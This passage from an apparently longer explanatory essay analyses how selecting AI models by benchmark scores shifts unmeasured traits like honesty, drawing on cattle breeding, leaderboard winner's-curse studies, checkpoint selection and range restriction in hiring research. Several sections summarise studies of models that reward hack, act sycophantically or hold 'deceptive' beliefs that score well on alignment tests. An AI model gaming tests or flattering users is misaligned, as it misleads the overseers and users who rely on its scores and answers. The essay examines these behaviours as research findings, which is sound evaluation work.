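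Developers usually select on several benchmarks at once. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* describes Lande's equation, which covers this case by adding a trait's direct and indirect responses to selection. The indirect response is the sum, over all other traits, of the trait's genetic covariance with each one times the strength of selection on that one. An unmeasured trait has no direct response, so it changes only through the indirect one. Selection on a benchmark that covaries positively with honesty can therefore offset selection on one that covaries negatively with it.

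Dairy breeding is a large-scale example of selection for one trait changing another. Between 1964 and 2004, American breeders selected Holstein cows mainly for milk, and annual yield rose by 79%, from 6,309 to 11,324 kg. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that the 2004 cows also took about 30 days longer to conceive. The University of Minnesota had kept one group of Holsteins unselected since 1964, alongside a selected group under the same management. Milk yield and fertility did not change in the unselected group, while the selected group followed the national trend in both.

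*Identification of loci associated with conception rate in primiparous Holstein cows* describes a debate over whether fertility fell because it was negatively correlated with milk yield or because breeders weren't selecting for it. In the herd that paper studied, the correlations were too small to distinguish from zero. The Minnesota cows are evidence against the second explanation, because their fertility held steady even though nobody selected for it.

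The correlation may also have changed over the decades. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* discusses the geneticist Douglas Falconer's 1960 argument that selecting for two traits together should make them more negatively correlated. Genes that improve both traits spread first, leaving those that improve one at the expense of the other. *SNP-based selection strategies reveal antagonistic and favorable genetic architectures* found that the correlation between milk and fertility in a simulated herd fell from about 0.65 to 0.34 over 50 generations, even though every gene selected improved both.

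One measurement of ρ therefore can't be used to predict far ahead. Walsh (2016), in *Univariate and Multivariate Selection*, says that measurements of the starting population are usually enough to predict a few generations ahead but have essentially no predictive power in the long run. Developers can change the relation between the score and the unmeasured trait by retraining their models, and breeders eventually intervened too. Cows' pregnancy rates have risen since 2000, which *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* attributes partly to selection for fertility and health and partly to better management.

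### A simulation of selection on alignment tests

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) applies repeated selection to simulated AI models. Each model is a set of "beliefs", and each belief has two numbers, one for how good it looks on an alignment test and one for its true value to the world. Models that score well on the test leave more copies in the next generation. Eicher varies the correlation between the two numbers from 0 to 1 and runs each setting 50 times.

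Average true value rose from zero to about 0.40 when the correlation was 1. When the correlation was 0, it ended at −0.03, which is not a detectable change given the spread of 0.12 between runs. The formula predicts both results.

With no correlation between how good a belief looks on the test and its value, a quarter of beliefs should be "deceptive" at the start, meaning that they look good on the test but have negative value. The final share was 35%. Selection made beliefs that look good more common, and half of those had negative value all along, so the higher share isn't evidence that the models got worse. Beliefs that look good and have positive value should have become more common to the same extent.

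Other versions of the simulation draw beliefs from three clusters: benign, neutral and deceptive. When only 10% came from the deceptive cluster, 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive, which Eicher calls troubling. But the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 32% includes all beliefs that look good but have negative true value, whichever cluster they came from. When each cluster supplied the same number of beliefs, average true value fell from about 0.03 to about zero.

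Selecting more strongly on test scores made little difference to final true value. Without mutation, the population soon consists of copies of a few original models, and stronger selection mainly speeds this up. With mutation, test scores rose from about 0.70 under the weakest selection to 0.96 under the strongest, while true value barely changed, from −0.06 to −0.08.

The simulation reasonably illustrates how a population can score better on a test without actually improving. It can't show how often real selection does harm, because Eicher chose the correlations and, in the basic model, never tried a negative one, for which the formula predicts a loss.

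### Selecting outputs and then training on them

Africa and Mani (2026) tested the prediction on real models in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. Consistency training teaches a model to agree with itself, often by fine-tuning it on its own answers. In one version, the model writes three answers to each prompt, and researchers fine-tune it on the one to which it gave the highest average probability. Africa and Mani applied seven such methods to 108 models that they had trained to misbehave, for example by reward hacking (getting credit without doing the task) or sycophancy.

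One proven version of the selection result covers a trait that is either present or absent, and it doesn't assume bell-curve distributions. Let η(s) be the chance that an answer with score s is misaligned. If η rises with the score, taking the top-scoring answer makes misalignment more likely, and the effect grows with the number of candidates. If η falls, selection makes misalignment less likely, and if η is flat, selection doesn't change the likelihood.

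They then measured η by sorting answers into ten groups by score. Most of the curves varied by less than ten percentage points. In a 70-billion-parameter model trained to reward hack, for example, the rate of misaligned answers ranged only from 47% to 56%, so selecting answers could have changed the rate by at most nine points. Yet after fine-tuning on the outputs of the various methods, reward hacking in models of that size rose by an average of 23 points.

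Reward hacking also fell without any selection, by 17 points in a smaller Llama model fine-tuned on a single unselected answer per prompt. Choosing the best of four answers cut it by 19.5 points and the best of sixteen by 10, although the theory predicts an effect that keeps growing with the number of candidates. These sizes are rough, since the paper gives the average reduction for one method as 27.7 points in one place and 21.5 in another, but selection still can't explain the drop from training on unselected answers.

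Only the curve for the smaller Llama model with instruction tuning sloped. That model's top-scoring answers contained less reward hacking than its lowest-scoring ones. Africa and Mani say selection should increase misalignment in this case, but by their own theorem, selection should reduce it. Reward hacking did fall in that model, by about 15 points on average.

Sycophancy is the best candidate for a real effect of selection. Fine-tuning on one ordinary answer per prompt, with no scoring, lowered it by 0.7 points, while four of the five methods that generate new training answers raised it by 4 to 8 points. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to scoring and selection. However, two of those four methods don't choose among candidates. One has the model revise a draft, and the other has it attach a score to its only answer. Of the two methods that do take the highest-scoring of several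 answers, one raised sycophancy by 4.2 points and the other lowered it by 1.7. In a separate test, an independent model picked the answers, and sycophancy rose in 18 of 20 runs, but by only 1.5 points on average.

The experiment separates the effect of choosing an answer from the effect of training on it. Choosing changes which answers go into the training set, and the slope of η predicts how much misalignment those answers contain. Fine-tuning changes the model in ways that depend on the style and content of the whole set, including features that every candidate answer shares.

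Selecting a checkpoint by score doesn't change the checkpoint. The candidates are whole models, so honesty and score may be related across checkpoints or developers even if the curves for one model's answers are flat. If a developer fine-tunes the next model on the winner's outputs and honesty drops, the fine-tuning itself may be the cause, rather than the selection. The developer could test this by fine-tuning a second copy on the outputs of a randomly chosen candidate and comparing the honesty of the two models.

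## Luck and near-ties at the top of a ranking

In the formula for how selection shifts honesty, luck lowers the benchmark's reliability, which makes the shift smaller. Luck also matters when someone simply picks the model with the highest score. That score tends to overstate the model's ability, and when several models are about equally good, luck largely decides which one ranks first.

### Why the top score is too high

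In the example of twenty candidate models, chance accounted for 36% of the variance in coding scores. Chance includes which tasks happened to be in the benchmark and which answers a model happened to produce. If the company chose a model before seeing the scores, chance would be as likely to help that model as to hurt it, so its score would be right on average. But the company chooses the model with the highest score. Good luck helps a model reach the top, so the top models have usually had more of it than the rest.

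This overstatement is called the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

With a reliability of 0.64, the best estimate of a model's true ability keeps only 64% of its lead over the average. For the winner, which scored 69 in a pool averaging 60, that gives

60 + 0.64 × (69 − 60) = 65.8

so the score is probably about three points too high. The runner-up scored 68, which gives an estimate of 65.1. If ability and luck both follow bell curves, the chance that the winner really is the better coder of the two is about 57%. In the earlier comparison, the company gave up six points of honesty for one point of coding. It should expect only about two thirds of that point to be real.

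The winner's curse is worst when many candidates are close together and the benchmark has few tasks. If one model is far ahead of the others, it will win with or without luck, and its score will be about right.

### Thirteen leaders on SWE-bench Verified

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the winner's curse on public leaderboards. Its main case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 real software projects. A score of 79% on this benchmark has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, the typical size of the luck in the score. Much of that luck is shared by all systems, because an easy set of tasks raises every score without changing the ranking. The researchers isolated the luck that does affect the ranking by resampling the tasks and re-ranking all the systems on the same sample.

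They drew 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and ranked all 173 entries on that draw. They then compared the winner's score on the draw with the same entry's score on all 500 tasks. The first is usually higher, because doing unusually well on those particular tasks helped the entry win. They repeated this 5,000 times and averaged the excess:

inflation = √(m/N) × average (winner's score on the draw − its score on all N tasks)

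Here m is 268 and N is 500. The square root scales the result down because a score from 268 tasks is noisier than one from 500. The draw is deliberately smaller than the benchmark because small gaps between the original scores are partly luck, and a full-sized draw would count them as real. In a smaller draw the noise outweighs those gaps, so nearly tied entries change places about as often as they would on a new benchmark.

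Two entries shared the lead at 79.2%, both running Claude 4.5 Opus in different agent software. Correcting for an estimated inflation of 0.90 points lowers their scores to 78.3%. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-placed entry in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues put 13 entries in the leading tier, meaning that at least one rank is plausible for all of them. That count treats a rank as plausible if it falls within a range covering 80% of an entry's draws, and widening the ranges to 95% raises the count to 24.

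During 2025 the top score on this benchmark rose 13 times, and seven of those gains were smaller than 0.90 points. A gain that small is weak evidence that the new leader is better. The seven gains weren't necessarily all luck, though, because each new record had to beat an old one that was probably inflated too, and the 0.90 figure comes from a snapshot taken in February 2026.

Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks in all. The estimated inflation ran from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and in 12 of the 14 more than one model shared the leading tier. Five of them illustrate the range:

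| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Adjusted | Entries in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 79.71 | 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20 | 78.30 | 13 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.25 | 98.07 | 1 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.00 | 65.93 | 5 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 82.93 | 19 |

The two benchmarks with only 50 tasks have the largest corrections. Tau2 Telecom also has a modest number of tasks, but its correction is small because its leader is clearly ahead. Inflation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

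The correction held up reasonably well in two tests. In the first, the researchers ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The winner's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 after. In the second, they simulated leaderboards where every model's true ability was known, and the correction cut the average overstatement from 1.41 points to 0.21. The typical error for an individual winner fell much less, from 1.97 points to 1.55, so the correction removes most of the average bias but can't be used to tell how lucky a particular winner was. The exact size of the correction is also uncertain. In a robustness check in the same paper, the estimated inflation on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 1.12 to 1.20 points, depending on how the tasks were resampled.

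This covers only the luck of which tasks are in the benchmark. Running the same model again would produce somewhat different answers, and the developer may have tried other versions that never appeared on the leaderboard.

### Private tries on Chatbot Arena

Meta tested the 27 private variants mentioned earlier on Chatbot Arena in the three months before it released Llama 4 in 2025. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* adds that Meta then made one model public, which ranked second. Google tested 10 private variants over the same period, and academic laboratories tested none.

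Chatbot Arena turns users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers into a rating that allows for the strength of each model's opponents. The calculation assumes that a model's results are a fair sample of its performance, and a developer who publishes only the best of several results breaks that assumption. In a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, picking the best of 20 variants raised the expected rating by about 50 points. (A summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points for just 10 variants, which doesn't fit.)

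The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one model to the real leaderboard. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which made the submitted models and competes on the leaderboard.

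LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objects that the simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ, and that the researchers chose that amount arbitrarily. LMArena estimates that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes gains about 11 points, and that the gain fades as new users vote on the released model. It also points out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so their scores weren't meaningfully different. LMArena did plan one change. If a developer tests more than 10 variants in parallel, the released model's score will be marked "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes.

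A rough calculation supports the LMArena operators' estimate of the gain from luck. After 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error of a win rate is about 0.9 percentage points, or roughly 6 rating points. The best of 50 equally good variants would then look about 14 points better than it is, which is close to the operators' figure. For the best of 20 variants to gain 50 points, the ratings would need a standard deviation of about 27 points, because the highest of 20 normally distributed ratings is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. Most of that gain must therefore come from assumed differences between the variants, unless the simulated models received very few votes.

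Real differences between variants remain as new votes come in. LMArena regards this as a benefit because the Arena has helped the developer find its best model, which is true if "best" means most popular with Arena voters. The software developer Simon Willison notes that voters tend to favour bulleted lists and answers of a particular length, which may have little to do with a model's underlying quality. Choosing among 27 variants by votes selects for whatever pleases voters, and the effect on other traits depends on how those traits correlate with pleasing voters.

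### How many hidden tries a lead can survive

Outsiders usually don't know how many variants a developer tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore ask how many hidden tries it would take for a published lead to stop being good evidence.

How large a lead the top variant needs to pass a significance test depends on how alike the variants are. Twenty-seven near-copies that fail the same tasks give a developer barely more than one chance at a lucky score, while 27 variants with unrelated errors give 27. In the cases Yang and Chen worked through, 27 related variants were equivalent to 5 to 19 independent ones. With a single try, a lead must be about 1.6 standard errors to pass the usual 5% test. With 5 to 19 independent tries, it must be about 2.3 to 2.8 standard errors.

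Agreement on individual questions can overstate how similar models' overall scores are. In one family of fine-tuned models, results on individual questions correlated at 0.90, but overall scores correlated at only 0.46. The overall score was an equal average of two benchmarks, one with 1,319 questions and the other with 14,042. The smaller benchmark produced about 91% of the chance variation in the average, and the models agreed much less on its questions. However, when the researchers treated whole subjects in the larger benchmark as the unit of chance, the correlation between overall scores rose to 0.92, so the estimate depends on what counts as luck.

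For most rankings, the number of hidden variants hardly matters because the published lead is too small to count as evidence anyway. Yang and Chen checked 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking based on six benchmarks. In 391 of them, the higher-ranked model's lead failed the ordinary significance test, even with no allowance for hidden variants. The median lead was about a sixth of its standard error. One third-place model passed, but its lead would no longer count as evidence if its developer had tried three variants.

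### Picking a checkpoint

Checkpoints from the same run are especially likely to be nearly tied. Chang, Zhang and Wu tested how much a developer really gains by picking the best one. They split the test questions in half at random, chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves. They did this 200 times for each of their 75 fine-tuning runs.

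The selected checkpoint beat the last one by 1.33 points on the half of the questions used to choose it. On the other half, it led by only 0.05 points (95% interval from −0.22 to +0.34), so nearly all of the apparent gain was luck.

Using more validation questions helped a little. Increasing the number from 32 to just over 300 raised the chosen checkpoint's accuracy on new mathematics questions by 0.32 points, and increasing it from 32 to 1,024 raised accuracy on common-sense questions by 0.87 points. Even with 1,024 questions, the chosen checkpoint beat the last checkpoint by only 0.09 points, too small a difference to distinguish from zero.

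Developers often choose on much less evidence. In Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, an engineer describes training a small model to answer questions by searching for information. Verma at first compared checkpoints on about 36 questions per dataset. The margin of error for a success rate p on n questions is

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

which for p = 0.5 and n = 36 is ±16 points. It falls to ±10 points with 100 questions, ±4.4 with 500 and ±3.1 with 1,000. When Verma retested on 500 questions, one checkpoint's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 55.6% on one dataset and from 41.7% to 35.0% on another. Some neighbouring checkpoints swapped places, though the best version of the model remained the best.

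The formula somewhat overstates how hard it is to compare two checkpoints on the same questions, because part of the luck cancels out. It also leaves out other kinds of error. In two of Verma's 500-question evaluations, the same model averaged 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma suspects the gap came from differences in the test set-up, such as how the software extracted the answers.

By the same formula, Microsoft's first screen of 19 test cases has a margin of error of up to ±22 points, so a good checkpoint may score badly by chance and never reach the larger benchmarks.

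### What equal scores can hide

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that a company's choice between two models with the same score can matter a good deal. They call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

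In one study, researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training, such as the model's starting values. On the standard test, accuracy averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, it averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. None of the correlations between accuracy on the standard test and accuracy on the corrupted images was distinguishable from zero.

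They found much the same with BERT, an early language model. They pre-trained it five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times, giving 100 models. In one experiment, the models had to work out whom a pronoun referred to. All of them scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but they differed widely in how far they relied on gender stereotypes about occupations. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and a model's accuracy on the task barely predicted this correlation.

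D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with a more familiar kind of failure, in which a high score depends on bad behaviour. For example, a skin-cancer classifier may look for the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. Every model trained to a high score on those images should learn to do the same. With underspecification, a high score doesn't require the bad behaviour, and some models that score equally well don't have it. In the notation used earlier for honesty, w = ρz + e, the ink marks are a case of strong ρ and underspecification is a case of large e.

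The 50 classifiers' scores on the standard test differed by no more than random errors would produce, so weak correlations between score and robustness are to be expected. The experiment is good evidence that the score is uninformative about robustness among nearly tied models. Across models of very different accuracy, robustness can still rise with the score, as it did for the classifiers in the earlier discussion of fine-tuning.

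### Does this still happen in newer language models?

Several recent studies have found the same pattern in newer models. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) covers language models that transcribe speech. Six training runs that differed only in seed had error rates within 0.04 points of each other on held-out recordings of the kind used in training, but up to 8.57 points apart on a different collection. For a model with eight billion parameters, the gaps were 0.06 and 2.66 points, but that comparison used only three seeds, and fewer runs usually give a narrower range.

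Safety behaviour also varies between training runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports five repeats of each fine-tuning experiment. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model's harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 150 small models the same safety training and measured how often their safeguards failed. About half of the variation came from the choice of pre-training data, 32% from the particular pre-training run and 19% from the seed used in later training. The margins of error on those shares are wide, but a good deal would still depend on chance after a developer had chosen the data and the safety training.

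Training can make some traits consistent across runs while others vary widely. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three copies of a 35-billion-parameter model, trained with different random seeds, all learned to reason in Greek every time, as intended. But the share of questions on which the model never gave its answer in the requested form ranged from 3% to 41%. Differences between seeds were larger than the effect of any change to the data or training method that the researchers tried. They estimate that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds for each version compared.

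Models can match even on the trait itself and then diverge with further training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes six branches of one model that differed only in their late pre-training data. After a first round of fine-tuning, they scored within a few points of each other on capability, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. All six were then trained in the same way on preferences between answers, and their refusal rates diverged. The branch whose late pre-training included safety data refused harmful requests most consistently. A developer comparing the six after the first round would have seen a tie, although the later difference was a lasting effect of the data rather than luck.

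Other results suggest that seeds matter less than these cases imply. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares ten pre-training seeds at each of five model sizes and finds training largely stable, with a few outlying runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measures how much models with different seeds disagree about the next word in a text. The models' predictions diverged early in training, then slowly converged again in the larger models but never in the smallest. If this trend holds at larger sizes, the largest commercial models may depend less on their seeds than the small models researchers can afford to train repeatedly.

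Agreement about the next word is averaged over ordinary text, though, and Fehlauer and colleagues found less agreement on rare words than on common ones. Two models could agree almost everywhere and still differ in how they respond to a question they can't answer. The studies that found large differences mostly looked at unusual inputs, where training gives a model less guidance, so the two sets of results are compatible. It is still unclear how large the differences are in the biggest models, which are too expensive to pre-train many times.

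### What luck does to an unmeasured trait

If luck in the benchmark score is unrelated to honesty, a model that wins by luck is on average as honest as the models it was tied with.

But when luck decides which model comes out on top, the company gets whatever honesty that model happens to have. Suppose 13 models are effectively tied in coding and their honesty varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, as in the example. The most honest would typically be about 33 points above the least honest, and a company that takes the top scorer could get either one. Real ties are often between related models, like the two leading entries built on the same Claude model, and their honesty would vary less. A company would have to measure honesty to choose the more honest of the tied models, but it would give up little or no coding ability by doing so.

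Chance also accumulates when a developer builds each generation of models from the previous generation's winner. Suppose honesty is unrelated to the score and half of a winner's difference from its own generation carries over to the next. Each choice then moves average honesty up or down by about 5 points. Over ten generations, the typical total change is about 16 points in either direction (5 times the square root of 10). With the same inheritance, a weak negative correlation of −0.1 lowers honesty by about 9 points over ten generations. A developer who finds that honesty has dropped 15 points since the first generation therefore can't conclude from that alone that selecting for the score caused a systematic decline, because chance could also produce a drop or gain of that size.

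## How selection weakens or reverses correlations among those selected

Outsiders can rarely measure the correlation between coding ability and honesty across a developer's whole pool of candidate models, because they see only the models that the developer released or those near the top of a ranking. Among these models, the correlation can be much weaker than in the whole pool, and sometimes it has the opposite sign. Personnel psychologists have the same problem, because they can only rate the work of people an employer has hired.

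### Selecting on the score itself

Suppose an ability test correlates at 0.50 with job performance among all applicants, and an employer hires the better-scoring half. Among the people hired, the correlation is only 0.33. The test works as well as before. The correlation is lower because everyone hired scored above average, so their scores vary less than the applicants' did, while everything else that affects performance varies as much as ever. Psychologists call this reduced variation "range restriction". It is direct when the employer selects on one of the two correlated qualities, as here, and indirect when the employer selects on a third.

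The size of the drop follows from the equation used earlier for honesty. With the test score z and performance w in standard deviations,

w = ρz + e

Selecting on z leaves the slope ρ alone, and it leaves the variance of e at 1 − ρ². It changes only the spread of z. Let u be the standard deviation of scores among the people hired, divided by the standard deviation among applicants. The covariance of z and w then falls from ρ to ρu², and the variance of w falls to ρ²u² + 1 − ρ². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

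restricted r = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

For the top half of a bell curve, u is 0.60. With ρ = 0.50, the numerator is 0.30 and the denominator is 0.92, so the correlation among those selected is 0.33.

A researcher who knows the restricted correlation and u can solve the equation for ρ. This is the standard correction for direct range restriction:

ρ = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1)), where U = 1/u

With r = 0.33 and U = 1.66, it returns the original 0.50.

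Stronger selection weakens the correlation further. For the top 5%, u is 0.37, and a correlation of −0.30 between coding and honesty in the pool shrinks to −0.12 among the models selected. Selecting them lowers average honesty by 0.62 standard deviations (0.30 times the selection intensity of 2.06), but a researcher who tested only those models might conclude that honesty has little to do with coding and that choosing by coding score is harmless. Because selection shrinks correlations in this way, a weak correlation among strong models between coding and another trait, such as honesty or the ability to work with others, is poor evidence that the two are unrelated in general.

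Selection on the score alone can't reverse the correlation, because u is always positive. If developers chose models only by coding score, and the chosen models showed a clear negative correlation between coding and honesty, the correlation in the pool would have to be negative too.

Indirect restriction usually has a milder effect. Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007), in *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*, give the example of three qualities that all correlate at 0.50. Removing the lower half on the third quality reduces the correlation between the other two from 0.50 to 0.41. The general formula for qualities A and B, when someone selects on C, is

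restricted r = (r_AB − c × r_AC × r_BC) / √((1 − c × r_AC²)(1 − c × r_BC²))

where c is the share of C's variance that selection removes, or 1 − u². For the top half, c is 0.64, so the fraction is (0.50 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16). Unlike the formula for direct restriction, this one has a subtraction on top. If A and B both correlate strongly with C, the result can be negative.

### The dispute over cognitive tests

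Researchers need u to correct a correlation, but few validity studies report it. Meta-analysts had generally applied the average u from the studies that did report it to all the others. In 2022 Sackett and colleagues argued that this practice had inflated the estimated validity of many hiring tests for decades.

Sackett and colleagues' argument depends on which studies report u. Mostly they are studies of applicants in which the employer used the test to hire, which can greatly narrow the range of scores. But most of the studies in the meta-analyses tested current employees, whom the employer had hired on other grounds. Unless those grounds correlated very strongly with the test, the employees' scores would vary only slightly less than applicants' scores. A correction suited to the first kind of study is much too large for the second. Where the studies gave no sound basis for estimating u,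 they therefore made no correction for range restriction.

| Predictor of job performance | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample tests | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Integrity tests | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Some of these changes come from newer data. Cognitive ability no longer stands out among the predictors, and it is easier to replace. Leaving it out of a battery of six tests cut the battery's validity from 0.66 to 0.46 under the older estimates, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 under the revised ones. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), which uses studies from this century, puts the validity of cognitive ability even lower, at 0.22.

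Other psychologists objected strongly, and Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) answered them in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*. One objection was that studies of applicants and studies of employees find similar raw correlations, which suggests that range restriction affects both about equally. Sackett and colleagues point out that many of the applicant studies in that comparison hadn't used the test for hiring. A 1984 review that separated them found an average correlation of 0.34 for current employees, 0.30 for applicants whose test scores the employer ignored, and 0.26 for applicants whose scores the employer used. The correlation is lowest where employers used the scores, which supports Sackett and colleagues. But nobody selected on the test in the first two groups, so the gap between 0.34 and 0.30 must have another cause, which could also explain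 part of the gap between 0.30 and 0.26.

Critics also defended the main source of the old figure, John Hunter's 1983 analysis of a test battery used by the US Employment Service. Hunter had no data on applicants, so he pooled workers from many jobs, treated their spread as the applicants' spread, and got a u of 0.67. Sackett and colleagues applied the same method to a newer dataset of about the same size, roughly 38,000 people, with a small allowance because people applying for one job are more alike than the workforce as a whole. They estimated that the applicants' spread was only 6% wider than the spread within jobs. With the same allowance, another team's reanalysis of the reports Hunter used gives a u of 0.86.

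The corrected correlation depends heavily on which of these values of u is used. Starting from a correlation of 0.31, the formula for direct restriction gives 0.44 if u is 0.67 and 0.35 if u is 0.86. The critics are right that omitting the correction understates validity, but on the reanalysed figures the understatement is small. *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023), a second reply, states that Sackett's team supports correcting whenever a study contains the necessary information.

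Steel and Fariborzi (2024) more recently supported small corrections in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*. They analysed 649 correlations from four periods and found that applicants for the same occupation have become more alike in ability, which they attribute to rising education. Researchers who base their corrections on the spread of ability in the whole population therefore correct too much, and in about 75% of cases the appropriate correction is now minimal.

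Cucina and Hayes (2023) raise a separate objection to the criterion, that supervisors' ratings may miss much of what good performance is. The reply accepts that this is possible but points out that most of the evidence about every other predictor depends on the same ratings. The debate continues, and several of the critics wrote a joint paper, *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025).

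The psychologists all accept the formula, but they disagree because the old studies didn't record who had been rejected or why. Outsiders who study AI models have the same problem when developers don't publish the scores of rejected checkpoints. The developer can test all its saved checkpoints for honesty and calculate the correlation in the full pool without correcting anything.

### Benchmarks across years and within months

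A pool can also be unusually wide, which makes correlations stronger. For example, two benchmarks might correlate at 0.50 among models from the same season. If a researcher adds older and newer models until the spread on one benchmark doubles, and the slope and scatter stay the same, the correlation rises to 0.76 by the formula for direct restriction with u = 2.

Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between them. A rank correlation compares the order of the models, not the distances between their scores. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. A model that does well in mathematics therefore tends to do well in coding and reasoning too, which is the main justification for placing models on a single scale of capability.

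Epoch AI warns that these figures depend on which models took each test. METR's Time Horizons benchmark has results for models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models six years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) compared 96 versions of leading models on 12 benchmarks and found an average rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and about half of the variation in that factor followed the models' release dates. After Zhu adjusted every score for release date, the factor's share fell to 59.6%. The estimate is rough, and the 95% interval for the change runs from a rise of 5 percentage points to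 a fall of 33. Zhu recommends that buyers choosing between current models compare those released at about the same time.

Results from shorter periods point the same way, but come from very few models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that four benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.90 among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. The average was 0.73 among seven models from the next six months and 0.43 among four later ones. Four models are far too few for a reliable estimate. The last group also included the first models trained to reason at length before answering, so the abilities themselves may have become less correlated. In a larger set of 19 models, Krakauer subtracted the trend over time and found that all ten correlations between five benchmarks were still positive, averaging 0.71. The trend therefore raises the correlations between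 benchmarks but doesn't seem to account for all of their size.

Models differ in ways that general capability doesn't explain. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for these differences with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation among models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains. The first component gave every benchmark in the analysis a positive weight and captured about half of the variation.

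The second component had positive weights on benchmarks that require long tasks, such as operating a computer or running a simulated factory. It had negative weights on tests of vision and very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI nicknamed it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, while the lowest five included GPT-5 and three versions of GPT-4o. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) summarizes the profile as strong coding with poor vision and mathematics.

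This second component is only borderline significant when compared with random data. Epoch AI still thinks it matches what Anthropic, the developer of Claude, was trying to build. If so, it is slight evidence that developers have to work on each ability separately, and that scores rise together partly because customers want all of them at once.

If two benchmarks, A and B, are positively correlated and on the same scale, their first principal component is A + B and their second is A − B. Selecting models for overall capability narrows the differences in A + B but leaves the differences in A − B as large as before. How well models do on A relative to B can therefore be the main difference among a single month's leaders, even if it is barely noticeable across six years of models.

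### Selecting on a total

Selection on a total is called compensatory because a high score on one quality makes up for a low score on another. Sackett and colleagues (2007) simulated this with two tests, A and B, that correlated at 0.50, and removed everyone in the lower half on A + B. The correlation among the people left was 0.05. When the two tests were initially uncorrelated, the correlation after selection was −0.47. The selected group contains hardly anyone who is weak on both qualities and many who are strong on just one, as with salespeople promoted on a mixture of sales and managerial talent.

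The variances of A + B and A − B show where these numbers come from. If A and B each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ, then

variance of A + B = 2(1 + ρ)

variance of A − B = 2(1 − ρ)

The sum and the difference are uncorrelated with each other, and if A and B are jointly normal they are fully independent. The correlation between A and B can be written in terms of the two variances:

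r = (variance of sum − variance of difference) / (variance of sum + variance of difference)

Selecting on the total multiplies the variance of the sum by some fraction k and doesn't affect the difference, so

restricted r = (k(1 + ρ) − (1 − ρ)) / (k(1 + ρ) + (1 − ρ))

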